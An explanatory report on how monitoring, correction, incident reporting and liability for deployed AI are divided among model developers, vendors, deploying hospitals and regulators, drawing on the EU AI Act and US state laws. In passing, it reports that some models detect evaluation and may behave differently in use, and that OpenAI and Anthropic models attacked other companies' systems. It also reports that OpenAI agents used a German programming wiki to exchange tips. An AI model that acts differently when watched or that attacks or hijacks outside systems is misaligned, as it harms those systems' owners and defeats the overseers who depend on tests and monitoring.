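# Who oversees deployed AI systems, and how responsibility is divided between developers and users

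## The parties to a deployed AI system and the duties in dispute

A deployed AI system is one that people have begun to rely on for real work. Someone then has to monitor how it behaves, correct it when it goes wrong, report serious failures and answer for any harm. Several organisations are usually involved. One company trained the underlying model, another built a product from it, and a third offers that product to its staff or customers. Regulators and auditors may also monitor the system from outside. Law, contracts and professional practice have only partly settled how these parties divide these duties.

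A hospital might offer patients a symptom-assessment assistant on its website. A patient describes their symptoms, and the assistant asks a few follow-up questions and drafts advice, such as resting at home, booking an appointment or going to the emergency department. A nurse reads the draft and approves or changes it, and the patient then decides whether to act on it. The hospital bought the assistant from a vendor, which built it on a general-purpose model. Such a model can do many tasks, and its developer supplies it to many companies for different products.

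This hospital is invented, but real ones closely resemble it. *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) describes the launch of PatientGPT, a chatbot that K Health built for Hartford HealthCare, a Connecticut health system that owns a stake in the company. Hartford expects to have invited more than a million adults to try it by the end of 2026 (HealthTech, 2026). In August, Atlantic Health launched its own PatientGPT in New Jersey with the same vendor (Atlantic Health, 2026). Vanderbilt Health has described the components of its system more fully than most: a language model from OpenAI, running in Microsoft's cloud, with the hospital's own triage protocols attached to each patient's question. Vanderbilt built the product itself, so the hospital is also the vendor, and the tool only helps patients write a clearer message to their care team, without giving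 medical advice.

### Who can change what

The model developer decides how to train the model, how it should respond to medical questions in general, and when to replace it with a new version. These decisions can affect every product that runs on the model, including those unrelated to medicine.

The vendor writes the standing instructions that go to the model with each conversation, picks the reference material and builds the ordinary software around the model. These choices can determine much of a product's behaviour. In PatientGPT, a general question gets a conversational answer, but when patients begin to describe their own symptoms (about a third of the time in Hartford's early testing), the chatbot switches to an intake mode that uses fixed clinical flowcharts. If the intake indicates that the patient needs urgent or emergency care, the chatbot stops answering questions. A vendor can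 rewrite such a flowchart or stopping rule without retraining the model.

The hospital decides whether to offer the assistant, which patients can use it, which records it can access, and how many nurses supervise it. It can also switch the assistant off. The nurse can change a given piece of advice but can't control what the assistant advises next. The patient decides what to tell the assistant and what to do after the conversation.

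Hospitals differ in when a clinician reviews an AI system's advice. A nurse who reads it before the patient does can stop a mistake rather than just find it the next day. During Hartford's pilot, a clinician monitored every conversation. For the wider launch, K Health's founder told Palmer, clinicians would review about 20 random conversations a day, and a separate AI agent would review all of them. The American Medical Association's *Intuitive AI portal "drives" patients where they need to go* describes a Permanente portal tool that connects a patient who reports chest pain to a nurse, who then takes over.

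These roles can overlap. A deployer that fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on data of the deployer's choosing, is also acting as a developer. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, covers this case in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). If the invented hospital trained its assistant further on ten years of its own triage calls, it would take over part of the developer's job.

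The word "user" refers to different parties along the chain. To the model developer, the user may be the vendor that pays for access to the model. To the vendor it may be the hospital, and to the hospital it is the nurse or the patient. *New Report*, a summary of work on monitoring by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as an open question how to reduce the burden on "the end user or customer", which could mean a sick person or the institution that signed the contract. If a rule requires users to monitor the system, a hospital with a quality department can comply, but a patient with a fever cannot. It is clearer to call the organisation the deployer and to keep "user" for an individual, such as a nurse or patient, who operates the system or acts on its output. An affected person is someone the output is about, who may never use the system. When a father types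 in his daughter's symptoms, he is the user and she is the affected person.

### Four duties

Responsibility for an AI system, which people often speak of as a single thing, covers at least four duties: to monitor the system, correct it, report its failures and pay for the harm it does.

Suppose the model developer releases a new version, and the assistant starts telling some patients with chest pain to wait for an appointment. The hospital is well placed to monitor for this, because it holds the transcripts and knows which of those patients later arrived by ambulance. Correction is harder, because only the model developer can change the model. The hospital can suspend the assistant, and the vendor can add a rule that sends every mention of chest pain to the nurse at once. Reporting means telling people who need to know and would not otherwise find out, including a regulator, the developer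 and the other hospitals that bought the same product. Whether a patient who was harmed can recover money, and from whom, depends on liability law and on the contracts between the three organisations.

Neither of these duties depends on the other. A hospital that spots the fault within a day and reports it to everyone may still owe damages to the patient who stayed at home that day, while a developer may be the only party able to repair the fault even if it owes nobody any money.

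Hartford's arrangement is similar. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Flaks, said in an interview in the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), "We are able to monitor and manage this." He thus claims that Hartford monitors the software and, at least in part, corrects it, although K Health engineered it. On paying for harm, Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai health system in New York, told Palmer that a hospital that puts its brand on a chatbot runs much higher risks than the maker of a consumer chatbot. The reporting duty seems the least settled. Palmer's article records no answer to Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati, who asked how anyone would detect a case in which the chatbot underrated a patient's symptoms and no reviewer flagged the conversation, and whether patients could report such a case themselves.

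### Why testing before release is not enough

Monitoring matters largely because tests can't establish in advance that the assistant is safe. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) gives several reasons why they can't. Developers mostly run such tests in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real people do. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so one good answer does not guarantee the next. Some models have also been able to detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

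Hartford's trial was careful but left questions about the chatbot's safety open. Its researchers first tried to provoke failures, a practice known as red-teaming, and found a failure rate of 8.5% in high-risk scenarios, including cases in which the chatbot underrated urgent symptoms. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, thought this rate was normal for real red-teaming but hard to interpret because the study did not specify the scenarios. A pilot of 400 real conversations followed, with no apparent safety issues. K Health's founder concluded that the product had passed, but other researchers doubted that 400 conversations were enough.

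A simple calculation supports the doubters. If a serious failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 400 is (1 − *p*)^400, which is still about 5% when *p* is 0.0075, or one conversation in 133. So 400 conversations without a serious failure are compatible, at the conventional 95% level, with any failure rate up to about 0.75%. Over 100,000 conversations, a rate of 0.75% would mean 750 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the calculation assumes that the reviewers caught every failure and that later patients resemble those in the pilot, and Turner expected real patients at full scale to be "messier, less predictable".

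Consumer products can reach the public with less outside scrutiny than that. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for the general public, in January 2026, and the first independent safety evaluation appeared on 23 February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The main finding, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists, was that the service underestimated the urgency of emergencies about 52% of the time.

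A more theoretical argument comes from NIST (2026), which in June announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating in AI security. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that someone has to keep monitoring these systems and doesn't settle who that should be.

### What there is to monitor

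Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, of a system that is at least partly in operation, and they sort it into six kinds. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | An example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Comparing the assistant's advice with the diagnoses doctors later made, before and after each model update |
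| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service | Logging how often the assistant stalls or fails to load a patient's list of medicines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether its output is clear and of high quality | Checking what patients take "seek care soon" to mean, and how often the nurse changes a draft |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Looking for attempts to make the assistant reveal another patient's records |
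| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and policies | Confirming that the storage of transcripts meets privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Finding out whether the assistant fills the region's emergency departments with people who need not be there |

No single party in the chain could easily do all six. The vendor or its cloud supplier would see an outage first, and the nurse would be the first to notice patients misreading the advice. Effects across a region hardly show up in one hospital's records.

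Functionality is often hard to assess, although it looks the most straightforward of the six. Assessing it requires ground truth, the correct answer known independently, and Rao and colleagues found that after deployment this is often late, expensive or missing. For the hospital, the ground truth is what the patient turned out to have. The hospital may have no record of this if a patient follows the advice to stay at home and recovers, or has a heart attack and goes to a different hospital. Sampling is also slow to find rare failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a thousand, reviewers who read 20 random conversations a day would see it about once every 50 days, however busy the service is. An automated reviewer that reads every conversation could find it sooner, if it recognises the failure.

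NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation developed the six categories through a fairly modest exercise. It drafted a first set from 23 papers, partly with the help of three language models, and then held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, respectively. These figures add up to 216, but the publication gives a total of more than 250. The staff did not record the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements from notes. The reading list grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025. In the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some overlap. The tally of roles does not list patients or other individual users.

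This makes the publication good evidence of what specialists worried about in mid-2025. It does not measure how often monitoring fails, and it predates most of the systems now in use. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share, so practitioners may be running into problems with nurses and patients that researchers have not studied much.

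### The open question

Rao and colleagues list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" and "Who is responsible for remediating incidents?" as separate unsettled questions, which supports the distinction between monitoring and correcting. One participant asked who could act on a problem once somebody had found it. Rao and colleagues did not try to answer either question, but they recorded barriers that would hamper any answer, including how little each party can see of the others' part of the system.

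NIST returned to the subject a year later with a workshop of more than 400 participants on incidents, meaning attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants were concerned that the party with a duty might be unable to fulfill it, because vendors and model providers may control the technical records and the ability to make repairs. They wanted contracts to provide for audit rights and notice of incidents. NIST plans further guidance but has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

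There are five competing views on who should be responsible. Some people hold developers responsible because they made the decisive design choices and know the system best. Others hold the deploying organisation responsible because it chose the system and controls the setting in which it runs. A third group would rely on the person who reviews the output or acts on it, in this case the nurse and the patient. A fourth looks to regulators, auditors and other outsiders, who can check the work of both companies and hospitals. A fifth would divide responsibility among all the parties, according to how much each was at fault and how much each could control.

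## The case for holding developers responsible

People who would hold developers responsible point to what a developer knows and can do. The company that built a system has its own test results, so it knows many of the ways the system fails. It can retrain the system or take it off the market, whereas a customer can often do little more than stop using it. When the company repairs a fault, the repair can reach every customer. If forty hospitals each wrote their own workaround for the same bad advice about chest pain, they would duplicate the work, and some would probably get it wrong.

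A developer can also pool what its customers see. A hospital that samples 20 conversations a day would come across a one-in-a-thousand failure about every 50 days. A vendor that collects the same daily samples from 30 hospitals has 600 conversations a day and would come across it about every 40 hours. Pooling helps only if the fault is in the part of the product that the hospitals share.

Officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, have made this argument publicly. At the end of July 2026, two of the largest model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had attacked other companies' systems, in Anthropic's case during cybersecurity tests. According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, a Commission official responded that the incidents showed how important it was for developers to carry out the necessary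 monitoring seriously. Vendors and model providers may also control the records and the means of repair, a concern raised at NIST's workshop on incidents that supports the same argument.

In the hospital's case, the argument applies to both the model developer and the vendor, and EU law gives each its own duties.

### What a high-risk system's provider must do

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on AI, in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. The Act places most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For the hospital's assistant, that is the vendor. A hospital that puts its own brand on a high-risk system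 already on the market becomes the provider in the vendor's place, although the two can allocate the duties differently by contract.

A system is high-risk if it is a product (or a safety part of one) that must pass an outside inspection under EU product-safety law, or if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains that the provider must describe the intended purpose clearly. A vendor that sells its assistant as a tool for writing clearer messages might therefore stay outside the category, while a competitor that advertises similar software for triage falls within it. The vendor can't avoid the category by stating one purpose and advertising another, because the Act's definition of intended purpose also covers sales material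 and technical documentation.

Article 72 requires the provider to set up a monitoring system, based on a written plan, that actively collects and analyses performance data for as long as the product is in use. The data is meant to show whether the product still meets the Act's technical requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the product interacts with other AI systems.

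The Act leaves the choice of measurements largely to the provider. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published more practical advice. Mondaq's summary, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, describes software that records indicators of the product's behaviour, raises an automatic alert when they shift, and displays them to the staff in charge. Periodic tests of accuracy and speed supplement these continuous measurements. For the hospital's assistant, a sensible indicator would be the share of patients with chest pain whom it advises to wait, with an alert if that share rises sharply after a model update.

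Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think its product breaks the Act's rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must tell its distributors and deployers. If the product endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. When a national authority orders a correction, the provider must apply it to every affected system it has supplied in the EU, so one order can fix the problem for all users there.

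Article 73 deals with reporting. A serious incident is a failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death, which the provider must report even if it only suspects a causal link, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first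 report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

### Duties on the largest models

Model developers have separate duties. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the model secure, track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor.

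A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to monitor their models after release and to send a first incident report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that signatories must assign within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in those roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report focuses on how the roles are assigned because that part of the commitment most needed clarification, so even a rule that holds the developer responsible leaves the developer to work out who will do the monitoring.

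Two American states have passed reporting laws for the same small group of companies. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report.

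The American laws define an incident much more narrowly. California's definition centres on catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and on developers losing control of their models. If a triage assistant gave one patient fatal advice, that would almost certainly not meet the definition.

| Rule | Who reports | Latest deadline | Status |
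|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Tied to the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
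| California, SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

### What the Omnibus postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for products under safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators wrote in the recitals that they did this mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, although developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

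Providers' duties to monitor high-risk systems after they reach the market and to report incidents seem to apply to no system yet. These duties are in Articles 72 and 73, in the Act's ninth chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. On a literal reading, providers have had them since August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed three sections of the third chapter, including Article 20 on correction and the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Cooley, a law firm, tells clients with systems on the list that their full high-risk obligations have moved to December 2027, which fits the view that the duties do not yet apply.

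Legislators also loosened the monitoring duty. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need a plan.

Older products may stay exempt for much longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules for it take effect, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, and further copies of the same design are also exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For other products, much depends on what counts as a significant change. If a vendor can replace the underlying model and still claim that the design is the same, its assistant could stay outside the rules for years.

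### One fault, from signal to report

Suppose the hospital is in the EU and the vendor launched its assistant for emergency triage in January 2028. Leave aside for now whether the assistant is a medical device. On 1 March the developer releases a new version of the model, and the assistant starts advising more patients with chest pain to book an appointment.

On 4 March the vendor's monitoring system shows that the share of such patients whom the assistant advises to wait has doubled. As far as the vendor knows, nobody has been harmed, so this isn't yet an incident. But the vendor has reason to suspect that the product no longer meets the accuracy requirement, so Article 20 already requires it to act. It could disable the assistant or send every mention of chest pain straight to a nurse.

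Suppose the vendor's staff assume the alert reflects a normal seasonal change. On 6 March the hospital discovers that a patient who followed the advice has died, and tells the vendor the same day, as deployers must. The vendor must report as soon as it suspects a link between the advice and the death, and by 16 March at the latest. It can submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

Article 73 forbids the vendor from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the causes, unless it first informs the authorities. The vendor can safely switch the assistant off, but experimenting with the live version to see what went wrong is risky, so it would be wise to keep an untouched copy. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission immediately. Meanwhile, the vendor has to warn its other hospitals.

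The model's developer, which made the faulty update, might not hear about the death, because Articles 20 and 73 don't include it among the parties the vendor must inform. The vendor would probably ask the developer for help, since the Act requires a written agreement between them on information and technical access. But if the vendor only added a rule about chest pain, it would solve the problem in its own product and leave the fault in every other product that uses the model. If the developer learns of the death and its model carries systemic risk, it has to consider whether to file its own report to the AI Office.

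The assistant might well be a medical device. In that case, the high-risk rules would start in August 2028 instead of December 2027. Article 73's reporting duty would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, so the vendor would report the death under EU device law instead. None of these reports would compensate the patient's family.

### How reporting has gone so far

So far, only developers of the largest models have to report serious incidents under the Act, and their record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of the July incidents before telling the public, according to TVN24. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about another incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, to leave each other results and tips. Infobae's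 *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) cites four outside researchers who attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems.

This case counts somewhat against the idea that the developer is the best monitor. OpenAI's own agents carried on for more than seven weeks. The public learned of it from Reuters, which drew on the researchers' work, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. OpenAI may have noticed first, since the Commission's spokesman would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. OpenAI disputed some of the researchers' interpretations, and has since said that it will develop standards for when and how to disclose such incidents.

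In another case, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI filed no formal report, a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Whether OpenAI broke the law is uncertain, because the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a model developer has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's July incident, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

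The dispute also concerns how far the Act reaches. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, yet it also requires developers of the largest models to assess risks that stem from development. A deployed product such as the hospital's assistant would not raise that problem. The harder lesson for the hospital is that the company best placed to see a fault can still be slow to notice it, or decide that it need not report it.

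### Objections and replies

Many developers have little idea what their customers do with a model. A developer may know only that a software company sends it many requests, and never learn that some come from people with chest pain. Even the software company can't easily find out what happened to a patient after the conversation, because the hospital holds the medical records.

The Act addresses this by requiring deployers to monitor the systems they use and report problems to the provider, which must actively gather such data instead of waiting for complaints. This could work well between a hospital and its vendor, who have a contract and regular dealings, but it works less well further up the chain. If somebody turns a general system into a high-risk one, its original provider must normally hand over documentation, warn of "known limitations and failure modes" and give technical access.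 But the provider avoids this duty if it clearly specifies that nobody may put the system to high-risk use. A cautious legal department will routinely include that restriction, so the company that knows most about the system's failures will not have to provide this help.

The objection therefore applies mainly to making developers responsible for all monitoring. It applies much less to their duty to correct faults, because a developer can repair a fault that somebody has shown it without knowing every use of its model.

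The claim that the developer alone can withdraw a model is false for open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers. The developer can stop distributing a faulty version and publish a better one, but can't delete or disable the copies that others already have.

EU legislators have made some allowance for this. Developers of open models need not supply the usual technical documentation unless the model carries systemic risk, in which case they owe the same incident reports as other developers. Under the Omnibus recitals, what counts as a reasonable corrective measure depends partly on how the developer released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases, though only in connection with the new ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. A stronger reply is that hospitals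 rarely use bare model weights. They buy products, and a vendor that builds one on an open model can still change it, suspend it or switch to another model, so the case for holding the vendor responsible still holds. The model's developer remains responsible for testing more thoroughly before release, since it cannot change or recall copies already in circulation, and for warning users when a fault comes to light.

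Some failures cannot be traced to a single developer. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident on one occasion. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and drove up prices without explicit coordination. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in a hospital if one company's assistant drafted advice and another company's software reviewed it. Each product might perform as its maker had promised, yet together they could let a dangerous answer through. Article 72 does ask providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, so the gap the paper identifies is more in the reporting guidelines than in the monitoring duty. Even so, neither vendor would have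 full records of what the other's product did.

Cost has moved legislators more than any other objection. A large company can employ a team to run a monitoring system and draft reports, while a start-up with a dozen staff may have to take engineers off the product to do it. Legislators conceded in the Omnibus recitals that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". But they blamed this largely on the late arrival of standards and national authorities, which is a reason to delay the rules, not necessarily to weaken them.

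The laws already reduce the burden on small developers in several ways. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations keep them out of the rules for the largest models. The AI Act requires a provider's monitoring system to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and its internal procedures to be proportionate to the provider's size. The Omnibus extends several concessions for small firms to medium-sized ones. But the reporting deadlines in Article 73 apply regardless of a company's size. This seems right, because a patient with chest pain is in as much danger from a small vendor's bad advice as from a large one's. The Act also allows an incomplete first report, which need not take a small company long to write.

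## The case for holding deploying organisations responsible

Suppose a vendor sells the same symptom assistant to two hospitals. One uses it for minor complaints during the day, and a nurse reads every draft before the patient does. The other runs it all night for anyone who visits the website, and a nurse reads a sample of its replies the next morning. A patient with chest pain is in much more danger at the second hospital because of how that hospital chose to use the assistant.

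People who would hold the deploying organisation responsible point to this control over how the system is used. The hospital also treats the patients, so it is often the first to learn that one has been harmed. It benefits from the system too, because if the assistant lets three nurses do the work of five, the hospital saves two salaries. It will be tempted to save a third unless it bears some of the cost of mistakes nobody catches.

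### The argument for regulating operators

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, has made this argument since 2018. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) advised regulators to concentrate on "operators", their word for deployers. Operators include a government agency that screens travellers with an algorithm and a company that vets job applicants with one, but not a developer who only publishes the algorithm. New and Castro reasoned that a biased algorithm harms no one until someone uses it to make decisions. Similarly, the law allows an employer to hold prejudices but not to hire on the basis of them.

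Under this proposal, a regulator would examine an operator that had broken an existing law and caused significant harm. The regulator would check whether the operator had controls to confirm that the algorithm was working as intended, such as sending cases with low confidence scores to a person, and whether the operator could find and correct harmful results. More careless operators would face larger penalties, and an operator that had done everything reasonable might face none. A hospital could therefore go unpunished even though a patient had died, and the family would have to rely on liability law.

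The Center for Data Innovation (2023) repeated the argument in a comment to NTIA, saying that operators "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". An example elsewhere in the comment helps to show why. Two housing authorities use AI to distribute financial assistance. One sets its system to minimise the number of evictions, while the other helps the family most at risk, then the next, until the money runs out. Both systems could work without error and still help different families. The comment uses this example to show that fairness has no single measure, but the example also shows how much depends on the deployer's choice.

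In 2018, researchers at MIT built an algorithm to plan bus routes and school start times for Boston's public schools. Its plan would have eliminated 50 of 650 buses, saved about $5 million, and distributed the convenient start times more evenly among racial groups. But some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and the district dropped the plan after parents protested. The algorithm did what the district had asked for. The problem was the district's decision to change so many families' mornings at once, which inspecting the code would not have revealed.

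More recent supporters usually speak of regulating "use". In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, yet anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), warned that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. He would regulate high-risk applications, including healthcare. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI developers and so has a financial interest in lighter duties for them, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

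Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several AI and data companies, adds a technical reason in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. He argues that nobody can test a general system in advance for every task, tool and setting, because some of the tools do not exist yet. He wants continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in practice, but he doesn't say that deployers should be responsible for that behaviour.

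This matters because a law can regulate a use without placing the duty on the deployer. The EU AI Act, for instance, places most duties for high-risk uses on the provider. NTIA cited the Center's comment in its report and accepted that the context of deployment strongly affects a system's impact, but concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable. The case for holding deployers responsible is strongest for decisions that only they make, such as staffing, and weaker for faults that come with the product.

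### What Article 26 asks of a hospital

The AI Act still gives deployers of high-risk systems many duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists in full. Like most of the provider's duties, these start in December 2027 at the earliest. Suppose, as before, that the vendor sells its assistant for emergency triage.

The hospital must take technical and organisational measures to use the assistant according to the vendor's instructions. If those instructions restrict the assistant to adult patients, a notice on the website may not be enough, because a father could still type in his daughter's symptoms. The hospital might therefore ask for the patient's age at the start and send children's cases to a nurse.

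The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who needs a manager's permission to overrule the assistant lacks authority, and one who has to review drafts while answering the telephone probably lacks support. The article doesn't specify how many reviewers are needed or the minimum time they must spend on each case.

The hospital must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only as far as it controls that data. It can't control how a patient describes chest pain, but it does control the records it connects to the assistant. It would therefore have to notice if the lists of medicines were two years out of date, or the records left out everyone who had recently moved to the area.

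The hospital must monitor the assistant on the basis of the vendor's instructions and pass relevant information to the vendor. If it has reason to think that the assistant may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the assistant and inform the vendor or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, even if no one has been hurt. In the chest-pain case, if a nurse had noticed on 5 March that the assistant was telling patients with classic symptoms to book an appointment, the hospital would have had enough reason to switch it off a day before learning of the death.

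After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the vendor, the hospital must follow the reporting rules that normally apply to the vendor. A hospital whose vendor has gone out of business would have to file the report itself.

The hospital must keep the assistant's automatically generated logs, as far as it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for triage, since a patient may learn only a year later that an early symptom pointed to cancer. If the logs are stored on the vendor's servers, the hospital may not control them, so it should secure access in the contract.

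The hospital must also tell its nurses and their representatives before it introduces the assistant, and tell patients that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. If the hospital is a public authority, it must check that the assistant is in the EU's database, and may not use it if it isn't. It must also cooperate with the authorities.

Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, says a health organisation should adapt its internal incident system to capture both clinical and technical failures of AI. When performance declines, the organisation can ask the supplier for an update, retrain staff, change its routines, or phase the system out and buy another. Norwegian patients can report adverse events through the same national website as health workers. This partly answers Turner's question about Hartford's chatbot, because a patient can report a failure that no reviewer flagged.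 But patients can only report failures they recognise, and one who was wrongly told to wait may never connect that advice with what happened later.

### When the hospital becomes the provider

A deployer can also acquire the provider's much heavier duties. Article 25 sets out three ways in which this happens:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
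- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and it either affects whether the system meets those requirements or changes what the system is for.

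Suppose the first hospital keeps the vendor's brand on the triage assistant. It enters its own telephone numbers and opening hours, and makes the assistant more cautious by lowering the urgency score at which it calls a nurse. The new score is within the range the vendor tested and described in the instructions. The change affects the advice patients get, but the vendor planned for it, so the hospital remains a deployer. If the hospital trained the underlying model further on ten years of its own triage calls, it would probably become the provider, unless the vendor's assessment had covered that too.

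A second hospital buys a general chatbot for drafting letters and summarising notes. The head of its emergency department writes a page of standing instructions for the chatbot to sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency. This takes an afternoon and involves no retraining. But emergency triage is a high-risk use, so by changing the chatbot's purpose, the hospital has become the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital now needs technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a monitoring plan, and it has to meet the provider's deadlines for reporting incidents.

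If the chatbot's original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to help the hospital, which could then have a manufacturer's duties for a product whose inner workings it can't examine.

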